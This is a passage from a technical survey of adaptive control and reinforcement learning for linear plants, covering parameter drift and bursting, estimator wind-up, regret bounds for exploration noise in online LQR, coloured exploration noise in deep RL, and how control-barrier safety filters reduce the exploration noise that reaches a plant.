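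For one parameter and slow updates, their test adds up the signal's energy at each frequency ω, weighted by the real part of a transfer function H(jω), which describes how the loop delays and attenuates that frequency. The adaptation is stable if the sum is positive. For example, if H(s) = 1/(s+1)², a double lag, the weight is 0.48 at ω = 0.5 and −0.12 at ω = 2. Adaptation is therefore stable with the slower sinusoid alone, but it drifts with the faster one alone, or with a mixture in which the faster one has more than four times the energy of the slower. Exploration noise with too much high-frequency content could thus cause the drift it was meant to prevent. The test assumes a stable loop and describes behaviour only near the intended operating condition, so it does not predict how far the drift will go.

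### How large a burst can be

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that small disturbances can cause large bursts for any estimator with two ordinary properties: it converges to whatever parameters reproduce informative data exactly, and it takes some time to do so.

The proof constructs the worst case in two phases. In the first, the regressor φ is varied but small, so small that the difference between the true model θ and a false model θ′ never changes the measurement by more than the disturbance limit δ. The disturbance is chosen to equal that difference at every step. The measurements are then exactly those the false model would produce, and a good estimator converges to it. In the second phase, the regressor grows in the direction θ′ − θ, and the estimation error jumps to

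(largest regressor size) × (distance from θ to θ′) + δ

The disturbance limit has almost no effect on the size of the burst. Prior uncertainty determines the size, because the worst false model is the one farthest from the true parameters within the set the designer considers possible.

The scalar plant's false model (0.15, −0.5) is a distance of 1.83 from the true one (1.2, 1). If disturbances can reach 0.01, they can completely hide this difference when the regressors are smaller than about 0.0055. When the regressor later grows to size 1 in the worst direction, the error is 1.84. Reducing the disturbances tenfold only lowers the error to 1.83, although the regressors in the first phase must then also be ten times smaller for the difference to stay hidden.

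Tsakalis's simulation of a feedback loop uses a disturbance that seems less contrived than one that precisely imitates a false model. The plant was an integrator. For 85 time units the reference signal was small and the disturbance opposed the output like additional damping, so the adaptive controller compensated by drifting towards positive feedback. When the disturbance stopped and the reference became larger, the plant no longer had the damping the controller had adapted to, and the output burst. The cycle repeated over 500 time units, and the bursts did not disappear. The simulation is only an illustration, since the proofs cover estimation and open-loop identification, not adaptive control.

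Tsakalis also proved that bursts can occur without a disturbance if the plant can change. Suppose the scalar plant rests at zero under the deadbeat gain of 1.2, and b rises from 1 to 2. The input is zero, so the change in b does not affect any measurement. The next time something moves the plant, the state follows x(t+1) = (1.2 − 2.4)x(t) = −1.2x(t) and diverges until the estimates adapt. Freezing the updates during quiet periods, a common remedy for drift, does not help here.

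### Estimator wind-up

Designers often make the estimator forget old data so that it can follow a changing plant. In recursive least squares, a forgetting factor of 0.98 multiplies the weight of all past data by 0.98 at every step. The estimator carries a covariance matrix P, the inverse of the discounted information matrix, which determines how far a new measurement can move the estimates:

change in estimates = Pφ × (prediction error) / (0.98 + φᵀPφ)

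In a direction with no new information, P grows by a factor of 1/0.98 per step. After 200 steps it has grown by

(1/0.98)²⁰⁰ ≈ 57

This is estimator wind-up. Nothing in the output reveals it, since the estimates themselves have not moved.

Suppose the estimates for the scalar plant are correct, the deadbeat gain is 1.2 and P is the identity matrix. The state stays at zero for a while, then a bump moves it to x = 0.1, and a disturbance of 0.1 arrives at the next step. The controller should bring the state to zero, but the disturbance leaves it at 0.1, and the estimator adjusts its estimates to fit the difference.

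| Quiet steps before the bump | Growth of P | Gain after one update | Factor on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.22 | −0.02 |
| 200 | 57 | 2.02 | −0.82 |
| 400 | about 3,200 | 3.12 | −1.92 |

The bump and the disturbance are the same in every row. After 200 quiet steps, a single measurement moves the gain most of the way to the limit of 2.2, and after 400 it moves the gain far past that limit. With P this large, the estimator in effect fits the newest measurement exactly and gives earlier ones no weight.

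Estimators without forgetting can also suffer a different kind of windup. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the standard adaptive law to an integral controller, which adds up its error over time. A persistent disturbance keeps adding to the parameters, and they can drift to infinity even though P is not involved.

### Error amplification in policy iteration

A model-free learner has the same weakness at a different point. In policy iteration, an error can grow both when the learner estimates Q and when it updates the gain.

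Errors ε in the costs used for the critic's least-squares fit can cause an error as large as ‖ε‖/√λ in the fitted coefficients h, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, the matrix that the fit inverts. If λ falls by a factor of 100, the largest possible error grows by a factor of 10.

For the scalar plant at x = 1 under u = −0.7x, a deviation e from the policy's action changes the cost of 1.99 by 0.59e + 2.99e². The true minimum is at e ≈ −0.1, which gives a gain of 0.80. Suppose the learner fits this parabola to estimated costs at e = −0.1, 0 and 0.1, each of which may be off by 0.014, or 0.7% of the cost. In the worst case, the outer two estimates are too low and the middle one is too high. The estimated slope is still correct, but the estimated curvature falls from 2.99 to 0.19, because curvature barely affects the cost at such small deviations. The estimated minimum moves to e ≈ −1.6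 and the new gain is about 2.3, outside the stabilising range.

With deviations of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same errors give a gain of 0.81. Tripling the deviations raises the smallest eigenvalue about 81-fold and cuts the curvature error by a factor of nine.

An unstable gain then corrupts the next update. The cost-to-go of an unstable policy is infinite, but the Bellman equation still has a finite solution. For k = 2.3, that solution is about −30x², which cannot be the true cost because a sum of squares is never negative. A learner that solves the equation without checking the sign gets a Q with no minimum in u.

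### Actors that follow the critic's errors

Neural actor-critics replace the parabola with a network and the exact minimum with gradient steps, but the actor still moves towards actions that the critic predicts will have low cost. Section 2's false critic, h = (1.50, 0, 1), fits all the undisturbed data on the scalar plant. At x = 1, it predicts that switching from u = −0.7 to u = 0, the action that minimizes its predicted cost, will cut the cost from 1.99 to 1.50, but the true cost of that one switch is 3.86.

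Optimisation also selects for such errors. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action that looks best will appear about 0.15 better than it is, or about 0.25 better if there are a hundred actions. In the adaptive controllers above, a disturbance had to push the estimates towards a bad gain, but an actor searches for the action with the most favourable estimate, so it can reach a bad one much faster.

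Annaswamy and Fradkov extend the idea of bursting to neural controllers. They consider a network trained until it performs well on one plant, whose parameters and disturbances then change. They call the resulting loop "highly prone to the bursting phenomenon", since the network's training may not have covered the new conditions. They argue by analogy, without an experiment, and describe the analysis of such loops as an open problem.

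The analogy is strongest where the data become less varied as the actor improves, and weaker in other respects. Many actor-critics train on stored experience, which can preserve varied data from early exploration long after the current policy has stopped producing much variation. A neural critic also generalises from tried actions to similar ones, so the critics that fit the data do not form a simple line or plane, and a small excitation eigenvalue no longer measures the error directly. The recovery stage differs most, because a burst of instability corrects the critic only if the plant runs long enough to record it. In a simulator the result is one failed episode, but a physical plant may be destroyed before the data are recorded.

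### Tracking without learning the parameters

Adaptive control researchers have a good reply to much of this, which is that a controller can work without an accurate model of the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that many schemes guarantee accurate tracking without persistent excitation, and they argue that a real-time controller should put tracking ahead of learning.

Deadbeat control shows why wrong estimates can still give the right gain. The controller always chooses the input for which the model predicts a next state of zero. If that prediction is correct while the current state is still nonzero, the real next state is also zero, so the gain must be 1.2. The estimates (1.44, 1.20) in the first table are wrong, but their ratio is 1.2, so the error does not affect the task.

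The general proofs use a Lyapunov function, a measure of total error that never increases. For a standard continuous-time scheme, it is a weighted sum of the squared tracking error and the squared parameter error, and it falls at a rate that depends only on the tracking error. Since the sum cannot fall below zero, the tracking error must go to zero. The parameter error only has to stay bounded, and it stops changing once the tracking error that drives the updates is gone.

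These guarantees depend on prior knowledge. For the discrete-time, noise-free case, Annaswamy and Fradkov list the assumptions:

- The designer knows the plant's order (how many past values its dynamics involve) and its delay.
- The designer knows the sign of the input's effect and a lower bound on its size.
- The plant has stable zeros, which means that the controller can in effect invert the plant without needing an input that grows forever.

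The second assumption rules out the failure that opened this section. Knowing that b is positive excludes (0.15, −0.5), and knowing that b is above 1/3 excludes every model on the line whose deadbeat gain would destabilise the plant. With a smaller lower bound on b, the theorem still guarantees that the signals stay bounded and the error vanishes. But a safety limit needs a specific bound, and the theorem's guarantee allows a transient like the 28-fold one in the table.

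The reply is also weaker for LQR than for tracking. Suppose the scalar plant runs under a gain of 0.3, so that x falls by only 10% per step, and the estimates are (0.917, 0.058). They predict that behaviour correctly. With both cost weights equal to one, the LQR gain for this model is again 0.3, so a certainty-equivalent learner has no prediction error and keeps the same gain. Its cost-to-go is 5.74x², compared with 1.95x² for the best controller. This can't happen in deadbeat control, where estimates that fit the data produced under their own gain always give the right gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1985 proof that, for noisy plants, estimates under a quadratic cost can converge to false values with positive probability.

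The basic theorems also don't cover disturbances, which caused the drift in the burst cycle. Designers have to either add a correction to the update rule or provide enough excitation.

Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, use the tracking guarantee to support reinforcement learning. They train a policy in simulation on a reference model, and an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant follow that model despite parameter errors. The basic theorem they start from assumes that the controller measures the full state and that the unknown parameters act through the same channels as the input, so the input can cancel their effect. Under these conditions, tracking does not need persistent excitation. They also prove that the parameters converge when excitation is present, and list avoiding bursting as one of the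 benefits.

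## How much exploration noise is enough, and what does it cost?

Exploration noise makes the estimates more accurate, but it also pushes the plant away from its desired state. Regret captures both effects. It is the extra cost a learning controller incurs over T steps compared with the best controller in a stated class, here the best linear feedback for the true plant. In online LQR, where the learner controls the plant while estimating it, the lowest achievable regret usually grows like √T.

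### Where the √T comes from

The scalar plant has process noise with variance one, and exploration noise e(t) with variance σ² is added to the controller's action. At the best gain of 0.79, a deviation e from the controller's action adds 2.95e² to the total cost. The exploration noise therefore adds an average of 2.95σ² per step, or 2.95Tσ² over a run of T steps.

The extra control cost caused by estimation error falls as the noise grows. Only e(t) provides data that distinguish the models that look identical under undisturbed feedback, so after T steps the error in b̂ has a variance of about 1/(Tσ²). An error in b̂ along that line of models shifts the LQR gain by about 0.27 times as much, and a gain error δ raises the average cost per step by about 3.5δ². Together these give an extra cost of 0.26/(Tσ²) per step, or 0.26/σ² over T steps. T drops out of the total because doubling the number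 of steps halves the extra cost per step.

With both constants set to one,

regret ≈ 1/σ² + Tσ²

Regret is smallest at σ² = 1/√T, where its derivative with respect to σ², −1/σ⁴ + T, is zero. The minimum regret is 2√T. For T = 10,000, the best variance is 0.01 and the two terms are 100 each, so the regret is 200. A variance ten times larger or smaller raises it to 1,010. With the scalar plant's own constants, the best variance is about 0.003 and the regret is about 170, but they still scale as 1/√T and √T.

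This calculation applies the final estimation error to every step, although earlier estimates are worse. With a constant variance of 0.01, a learner that re-estimates at every step incurs an estimation cost of about 1/(0.01t) at step t, which adds up to about 980 instead of 100. A variance of 1/√t reduces this cost by adding more noise at the start. The variance falls from 1 to 0.01 over the 10,000 steps, and the total cost is about 200 from noise and 100 from estimation error. The designer also doesn't need to know T in advance.

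### Why an earlier schedule gave T^(2/3)

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare this schedule with an earlier one by Dean and colleagues, whose variance fell only as t^(−1/3). Dean and colleagues used a robust controller, designed to tolerate any model error up to a given size ε. Their guarantee on its extra cost was proportional to ε, which is of order 1/(σ√T). Over T steps the regret bound was therefore

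√T/σ + Tσ²

This sum is smallest when σ² is of order T^(−1/3), and its minimum grows like T^(2/3). With unit constants and T = 10,000, the best variance is 0.029 and the total is about 880.

Mania and colleagues proved that the extra cost of certainty equivalence is proportional to ε² once ε is small enough, because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. This turns the first term into 1/σ². On the scalar plant with unit process noise, the average cost per step is 1.95 with the best gain, 1.99 with a gain of 0.7 and 2.13 with a gain of 0.6. The gain of 0.6 is about twice as far from the best gain as 0.7 is, but it adds five times as much to the average cost. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that certainty equivalence with added noise reaches √T regret.

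Certainty equivalence achieves the faster rate, but it is guaranteed to stabilise the plant only when the model error is much smaller than the robust controller requires. No single error tolerance works for all plants. Mania and colleagues give the example of a plant with a = 1 and b = ε, which feedback can stabilise. If b is estimated as 0, the error is only ε, but no controller can stabilise the estimated model. In their comparison, robust design is better while uncertainty is moderate, and certainty equivalence is better once the estimates are good.

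### A lower bound that matches

More sophisticated exploration cannot improve on √T in general. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that for any algorithm and any plant that meets a non-degeneracy condition, there is a nearby plant on which the regret is at least of order

√(d_u² d_x T)

where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of states. Certainty equivalence with random noise matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and an added term of order d_x². Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the leading term, while doubling the number of states raises it by 41%.

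The proof starts from the indistinguishable plants (A + DK₀, B + D), where K₀ is the best gain for (A, B). Their best gains differ, so an algorithm has to deviate from K₀ to learn which plant it is controlling, which adds regret. The matrix D has d_x d_u entries, and the squared estimation error along those directions falls only as 1/√t. In the other d_x² directions, process noise excites the plant, so the squared error falls as 1/t and adds only logarithmic regret.

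Recent work has improved other aspects of the algorithms while keeping this rate. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) changes the state weights in the LQR cost so that the controller explores uncertain directions, and the controller can typically still be redesigned by solving an ordinary LQR problem. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) still adds an exploratory signal but doesn't need an initial stabilising controller.

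A learner can also set the noise from its own data instead of following a fixed schedule. Huang and Zhou (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a fixed schedule takes a lot of tuning and can only move the noise in one direction, even when the current level is wrong. Their actor-critic adapts both the policy's variance and the reward for randomness. It had lower regret than the fixed schedules in simulation, but its proven regret bound, N^(3/4) over N iterations, is the same as that of the best fixed schedule. Their plants have one state and no cost on the input, so the result does not carry over directly to standard LQR.

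### When other noise does the exploring

Prior knowledge can make exploration noise unnecessary if it covers what only that noise would reveal. Suppose the designer knows that b = 1 on the scalar plant. Then only a is unknown, and process noise keeps x moving enough to estimate it, so the extra cost per step falls as 1/t without exploration noise. With unit constants, the total over 10,000 steps is about 10 instead of 200. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) proves an expected regret of order log² T when B is known.

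Knowing A instead of B can also be enough. A learner can estimate a − bk from feedback without exploration noise, so if it knows a, it can solve for b unless k is zero. For this reason, *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) requires K K^T to be positive definite for the optimal gain K. The 2020 paper also proves a √T lower bound on regret when only B is unknown, even for one input and one output. The two results are compatible because an optimal gain close to zero produces almost no input to learn from.

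When sensors are noisy, a good controller filters past measurements, and this memory can let natural disturbances replace exploration noise. In *Logarithmic Regret Bound in Partially Observable Linear Dynamical Systems*, Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020) prove that regret for such plants grows as polylog(T), a power of log T. They assume that the plant is stable without control and that the controllers they consider persistently excite it, and they measure regret against the best controller in that set.

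Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, gives a general test for linear plants with noisy sensors. For each pair of candidate models it uses three squared distances:

- g is the difference between their best controllers.
- d is the difference between the data they produce under the same controller without exploration noise.
- b is the difference between their responses to inputs.

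The available information is d + g·b. Liu finds the smallest exponent ρ ≥ 1 for which this information is at least a constant times g^ρ for every nearby pair of models. On the scalar plant's line, d is zero and b is proportional to g, so the information is proportional to g² and ρ = 2. If b is known, d is proportional to g and ρ = 1.

| Case | Noise variance at step t | Growth of regret | Increase from T = 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
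|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 1/t | log T | 1.5 times |
| ρ = 3/2 | t^(−2/3) | T^(1/3) | 4.6 times |
| ρ = 2 | t^(−1/2) | √T | 10 times |
| Models need different controllers but no data separate them | no schedule helps | T | 100 times |

In Liu's example of the last case, one state affects the cost but no sensor measures it. The input moves only that state, so exploration noise never changes a measurement. If the cost depends only on measured outputs and inputs, this can't happen, and the regret grows no faster than √T.

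### Gaussian noise, sinusoids and noise in the gain

The regret bounds depend mainly on the variance of the noise, so the designer has some freedom in choosing its distribution. Liu's controller randomly adds either +σ or −σ to each input. At σ = 0.1, Gaussian noise with the same variance would exceed 0.3 in magnitude about 27 times in 10,000 steps, which matters when the plant must stay within limits.

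A sum of sinusoids is also bounded, and the designer can put its power at frequencies the plant responds to. This helps when the plant filters out fast inputs, because much of the power in white noise would then have little effect. But the designer has to include enough frequencies for the number of unknowns.

Noise in the policy's parameters changes the gain instead of being added directly to the action. With u = −(k + δ)x, the action deviates from its usual value by −δx, so the noise has no effect and provides no information when the plant is at rest. A fixed δ also gives data from only one more gain, so the learner has to draw new values of δ to identify a critic with several coefficients.

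### Designed excitation for polynomial features

Choosing frequencies is harder with a critic because it learns from products such as x² and xu. Two states that follow sin t and cos t are persistently exciting by themselves, but their squares always add up to one. If a continuous-time critic learns from the rates of change of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², the rates of the two squares always cancel, so it gets no information about the direction (1, 0, 1).

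In *Excitation for Adaptive Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems in Differential Games*, Karg, Köpf and colleagues (2021) developed a way to avoid such cancellations. They write the desired state trajectory as a sum of sinusoids, work out which frequencies appear in each polynomial feature, and exclude the combinations that could cancel. They then invert the plant's equations to find the input that produces the trajectory.

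The method was tested on a simulated game in which two controllers act on a plant with two states, and each learns three coefficients. With white Gaussian probing noise, the second controller's coefficients took 3,392 seconds to converge. With each of three designed signals, they took 247, 482 and 477 seconds respectively, so the best signal cut the time by 92.7%. The last two signals have the same frequencies, but one has twice the amplitude of the other. This made almost no difference because the learning rates were scaled to the size of the regressor.

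That scaling also means the comparison doesn't measure regret. The learning rates imply a largest squared regressor of 21 under probing noise and between 125 and 1,670 under the designed signals, so the faster learning came with larger plant movements. The method also needs the plant's equations in advance. A learner without them would have to design its excitation from an estimated model, which this single simulation doesn't test.

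### Coloured noise in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the main choice has been how strongly to correlate the noise from one step to the next. Engineers describe this by colour. The power of coloured noise at frequency f is proportional to f^(−β), with β = 0 for white noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. A larger β makes the noise vary more slowly and smoothly.

The early algorithms DDPG and TD3 added either white noise or Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, a random walk pulled back towards zero, to the actions. Researchers later tried adding noise to the policy's parameters, and a 2022 comparison found that the best type and scale of noise depended on the task. In 2023, Eberhard and colleagues recommended pink noise as a default because it performed about as well as the best fixed colour for each task.

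López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, tested that advice on four simulated robot tasks, three with an arm and one with a hand. They trained soft actor-critic with 49 combinations of starting and final noise colour, and with generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which perturbs the action through randomly drawn parameters that change only occasionally. They ran each strategy 30 times on each task, for a total of 6,000 runs. The table shows averages over the four tasks. The two learning columns are in standard deviations of the white-noise runs, and jerk measures how abruptly the actions change.

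| Exploration noise | Learning efficiency | Final performance | Jerk relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| White fading to red | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Red fading to white | +0.32 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

No strategy significantly improved final performance over white noise. Correlated noise helped the robots learn sooner, but mainly on a target-reaching task and when used early in training. On a pick-and-place task, 15 of the 48 coloured strategies learned significantly more slowly than white noise. López and Cruz recommend fading towards red noise only because it makes the movements much smoother. They chose the task-specific training settings in pilot runs with white noise, which may have disadvantaged the other strategies, including gSDE.

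*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) offers one reason the results vary, which is that white noise suits small spaces and red noise suits large ones. López and Cruz tested both on an untrained robot arm in episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise and 61.4 cm with red. Travelling farther helps a robot that earns a reward only at a distant goal.

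Correlated noise has no such advantage in LQR, because every state has a cost the learner can use. At the scalar plant's best gain, noise of variance σ² adds 2.95σ² per step to the cost, whether it is white or correlated. White noise is unrelated to the current state, so all of it helps to separate a from b. Correlated noise is partly predictable from the state, because earlier noise has moved the plant in the same direction. If successive values have a correlation of 0.95 and process noise is negligible, only about 11% of the variance helps. When process noise is much stronger than the exploration noise, this loss is small.

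### Switching the noise off

The √T analysis assumes that the plant never changes. If the designer turns the exploration noise off once the estimates settle, process noise still lets the learner estimate a − bk, but not a and b separately. Simchowitz and Foster's indistinguishable plants show what the learner can then miss, and the scalar plant gives a rough idea of how much control performance can suffer.

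Suppose b rises from 1 to 2 and a from 1.2 to 1.99 while the gain stays at 0.79. Each step still shrinks the state to 41% of its previous value, so the change can't be detected from the data. The plant remains stable, but the best gain is now 0.88, and keeping the old one raises the cost by 0.075 per step. Over 10,000 steps that is about 750, several times the cost of well-chosen exploration noise over the same period.

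If b doubles and a stays the same, the learner can detect a change but can't tell which parameter caused it. The state is now multiplied by −0.39 at each step, which would also happen if a had fallen by 0.79. A learner that attributes the whole change to a lowers the gain to 0.21. This raises the average cost per step from 1.92 to 2.63, whereas the best gain of 0.50 would reduce it to 1.30. Data collected under the new gain provides a second equation relating a and b, so a learner that keeps updating and discards data from before the change can correct the mistake.

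Fading the noise out causes a milder version of the same problem. With unit process noise and an exploration variance of 0.01, the learner needs about 400 steps after a change to estimate b with a standard error of 0.5. If the variance instead decays as 1/√t, it is 0.001 after a million steps, and the same estimate takes 4,000 steps. If the designer expects a change about every N steps, and the learner can recognise each one and start again, the earlier calculation suggests keeping the variance near 1/√N. For changes every 10,000 steps and unit constants, this adds about 0.02 per step to the control cost for as long as the plant runs.

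## What does a safety filter do to the noise that reaches the plant?

The regret calculations are based on the noise that reaches the plant, which may be much less than the designer added. A safety filter passes almost all of the added noise when the policy's action is well inside what the filter allows, and almost none when the action is far outside. With several inputs, the filter mainly removes noise in the input direction that affects safety.

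### Clipping at a fixed state

Hold the state fixed, and let μ be the policy's noise-free action. The designer adds Gaussian noise e with standard deviation σ, and the filter caps the sum at c:

executed action = min(μ + e, c)

A barrier filter on the scalar plant clips the action at an upper limit. For example, the limit is −0.06 when x = 0.8 and η = 0.5. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) gives the general distribution of clipped actions. The probability density is unchanged inside the bounds, and all the probability beyond a bound collects at that bound.

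Let d = (c − μ)/σ be the distance from the noise-free action to the cap in standard deviations, which is negative if the action is beyond the cap. With φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the mean of the executed action is μ + σm and its variance is σ²v, where

m = d(1 − Φ(d)) − φ(d)

v = Φ(d) − dφ(d) + d²(1 − Φ(d)) − m²

*Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) derives the mirror-image formulas, for a Gaussian variable whose negative values are set to zero. If the noise-free action is exactly at the cap, then d = 0, m = −φ(0) ≈ −0.40 and v ≈ 1/2 − 0.40² ≈ 0.34.

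| Noise-free action | Shift in the mean | Noise variance left | Samples needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ inside the cap | −0.01σ | 96% | 1.04 times |
| 1σ inside the cap | −0.08σ | 75% | 1.3 times |
| At the cap | −0.40σ | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 1σ beyond the cap | −1.08σ | 6.8% | 15 times |
| 2σ beyond the cap | −2.01σ | 0.57% | 175 times |

The last column refers to a learner that estimates the input's effect b by comparing executed actions with the next states over many visits to the same state. The variance of its estimate is

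(process noise variance) / (number of samples × variance of the executed action)

Suppose σ and the standard deviation of the process noise are both 0.1. Without a filter, the learner needs 100 samples for a standard error of 0.1 in b̂. With the filter, it needs about 290 samples if the noise-free action is at the cap, 1,460 if the action is one σ beyond the cap, and 17,600 if it is two σ beyond.

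This comparison assumes that the next state depends linearly on the input, that the process noise is independent of the input and that nothing else varies the input. It also assumes that the learner has no useful data from other states. On the scalar plant, b is the same in every state, so a learner could estimate it from data collected near zero, where the filter doesn't change the input. The loss is more serious if the plant spends most of its time near the limit, or if the input has a different effect there, as braking does on a wet stretch of road.

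The learner also has to record the executed action. If it records the proposed one, its estimate of b shrinks by the factor Φ(d), the share of proposals that pass unchanged. This factor is 0.5 when the mean proposal is at the cap, 0.16 when it is one σ beyond and 0.02 when it is two σ beyond, and more data will not correct the error. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) reports a similar mismatch even without a safety filter: designers usually clip the actions of Gaussian policies to the actuator's bounds but update the policies as if no clipping had happened. This mismatch also affects the policy gradient.

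### When the policy's action reaches the cap

A good regulator's actions rarely come near the cap. At x = 0.8 the LQR action is −0.63, 5.7 standard deviations below the cap if σ = 0.1. The filter removes much of the noise when the policy pushes towards the cap, either because the best operating point is there, as with a machine that is most productive at top speed, or because the policy is wrong.

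The false model (−0.2, −1), for example, led to an LQR gain of 0.10. With this gain, the real state grows until the filter intervenes at x = 0.83. At x = 1 the policy proposes −0.1, but the filter caps the action at −0.2. With σ = 0.1, the noise-free action is one standard deviation above the cap, and 6.8% of the noise variance reaches the plant. With σ = 0.05, it is two standard deviations above, and only 0.57% does. The filter prevents the crash this policy would cause, but it also removes most of the noise that could reveal to the learner that its estimate of b has the wrong sign.

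In this example, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the executed variance by 48, compared with four without the filter. More proposals fall below the cap, and the extra variation consists of moves away from the limit.

The variance that remains after the filter also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. When the noise-free action is at the cap, noise that takes only the values +σ and −σ keeps 25% of its variance, less than Gaussian noise keeps. When the noise-free action is one σ above the cap, this two-valued noise keeps none of its variance, because both possible proposals are at or above the cap. Gaussian noise still keeps some, but only because its tail extends below the cap.

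*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a safety filter under weak and strong noise. The controller sets the acceleration of a mass (a double integrator) to make it track a reference. The filter left the input almost unchanged when there was no noise and changed it substantially when the noise was strong. It also began correcting the input before a violation occurred, so a filter can start removing noise while the plant is still some distance from the limit. The experiment tested safety and tracking, but did not measure how much a learner could have inferred from the filtered data.

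### Several inputs

With several inputs, a barrier filter corrects the action in only one direction at a time for each limit. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, write out the solution for one limit. The barrier condition is linear in the input, so at any given state it has the form

nᵀu ≤ c

where n is a vector of length one, and c depends on the state. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface that separates allowed from forbidden inputs. It is also the direction in which the input reduces the barrier function h fastest. If the filter weights all inputs equally, then

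executed action = proposed action − n · max(0, nᵀ(proposed action) − c)

The component along n is clipped exactly as in the one-dimensional example, and the perpendicular components pass unchanged. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, its covariance after the filter is

σ²[I − (1 − v)nnᵀ]

with v from the formula above. One eigenvalue is vσ², and the others are still σ².

The total variance is therefore a poor measure of how much the filter hinders learning. For a robot arm with seven inputs and a noise-free action two σ beyond the cap, 86% of the total noise variance passes through the filter, but the learner needs 175 times as many samples to learn the effect of the input along n as it would without the filter. The filter itself relies on this effect, which determines how strongly the plant responds when the filter pulls it away from the limit.

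Suppose two equally powerful heaters warm a tank that must not exceed a certain temperature. While the filter is active, it fixes the sum of the two inputs, so only their difference can vary. The learner can discover that the heaters are equally powerful, but not how powerful they are.

A designer can weight the filter so that it alters some inputs more readily than others. Unequal weights change the direction of the correction, but the noise is still lost along n, because an active filter always holds nᵀu at c. If the tank's filter corrects only the second heater, that heater has to offset every change in the first. Each input then varies as much as the original noise did, although their sum is constant. The lost noise can therefore be detected from the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix, but not from the variance of each input.

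A safety filter removes noise from more input directions when more independent barrier conditions are active. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives the executed action for any number of barrier conditions. Every active condition holds as an equality, so k independent active conditions leave noise in only m − k of the m input directions. A plant with two inputs therefore loses all its noise in a corner of the safe set where two such conditions are active, and its input then depends only on the state.

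### Switching to a backup controller

A filter that switches to a deterministic backup controller removes all the exploration noise while the backup is active, including noise in directions that don't affect safety. For example, when a drone flies too close to a wall and the backup takes over, the drone loses its noise parallel to the wall as well as its noise towards the wall.

While the backup controller is running, the input is again a fixed function of the state. If the scalar plant's backup controller is u = −1.2x, every step under it gives the learner the same equation, a − 1.2b = 0. Switching between the policy and the backup adds a different kind of variation, because their gains differ.

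The noise that the filter accepts also varies less than the original. If the state is again fixed, and the filter accepts every proposal up to the cap and replaces the others with the backup action, the accepted noise follows a truncated normal distribution. A textbook chapter by Greene gives the variance of this distribution. When the noise-free action is at the cap, the filter accepts half the proposals, and their noise has 36% of the original variance. When the noise-free action is two σ beyond the cap, the filter accepts 2.3% of proposals, with 11% of the variance. Averaged over all steps, and leaving out the jumps to the backup action, 18% of the noise variance remains in the first case and 0.26% in the second. A filter that only clips keeps roughly twice as much variance in both cases.

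Filters with the same backup controller can differ in how often they use it. Model predictive shielding considers only one time for switching to the backup, after one control interval. A later method, gatekeeper, tests a range of switching times and follows the policy for as long as it can. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy's action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. The proof assumes the policy is a fixed function of the state. To simulate a noisy policy several steps ahead, a designer would have to draw the noise in advance or allow for its worst values. Allowing for the worst values would make the filter accept fewer of the policy's actions.

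A third method, the backup control barrier function, uses the backup controller only to determine which states are recoverable. It then executes the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the plant in those states, so noise parallel to the constraint surface still reaches the plant.

### A smaller range of states

The regressor contains the state as well as the input, and the filter restricts both. If the filter keeps the state x between −r and r, the state contributes at most Nr² of information over N steps, so the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix cannot exceed Nr². Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.1 lowers this bound by a factor of 100. Stronger noise cannot compensate, because the filter must also keep the next state within the limit, which on the scalar plant keeps the input between −2.2r and 2.2r.

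The restriction is more severe for a critic that learns from x², xu and u². These features scale with r² and the information they provide scales with r⁴, so the same tenfold tightening reduces the most information they can provide by a factor of 10,000. If the errors in the measured costs stay the same size, the learner needs correspondingly more data.

A smaller range can also help. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) puts a predictive filter inside the training loop and argues that this speeds up convergence because the agent spends no trials on unsafe states or crashes. The argument is reasonable for an agent that will always run with the filter and never needs to know what happens outside the safe set. It does not cover states at the edge of the safe set, which the agent may still visit often and where the filter removes the most noise.

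### Unwanted equilibria

An active filter can also bring the plant to rest. On the scalar plant with η = 0.5, the upper cap is

u = 0.5 − 0.7x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.5x(t)

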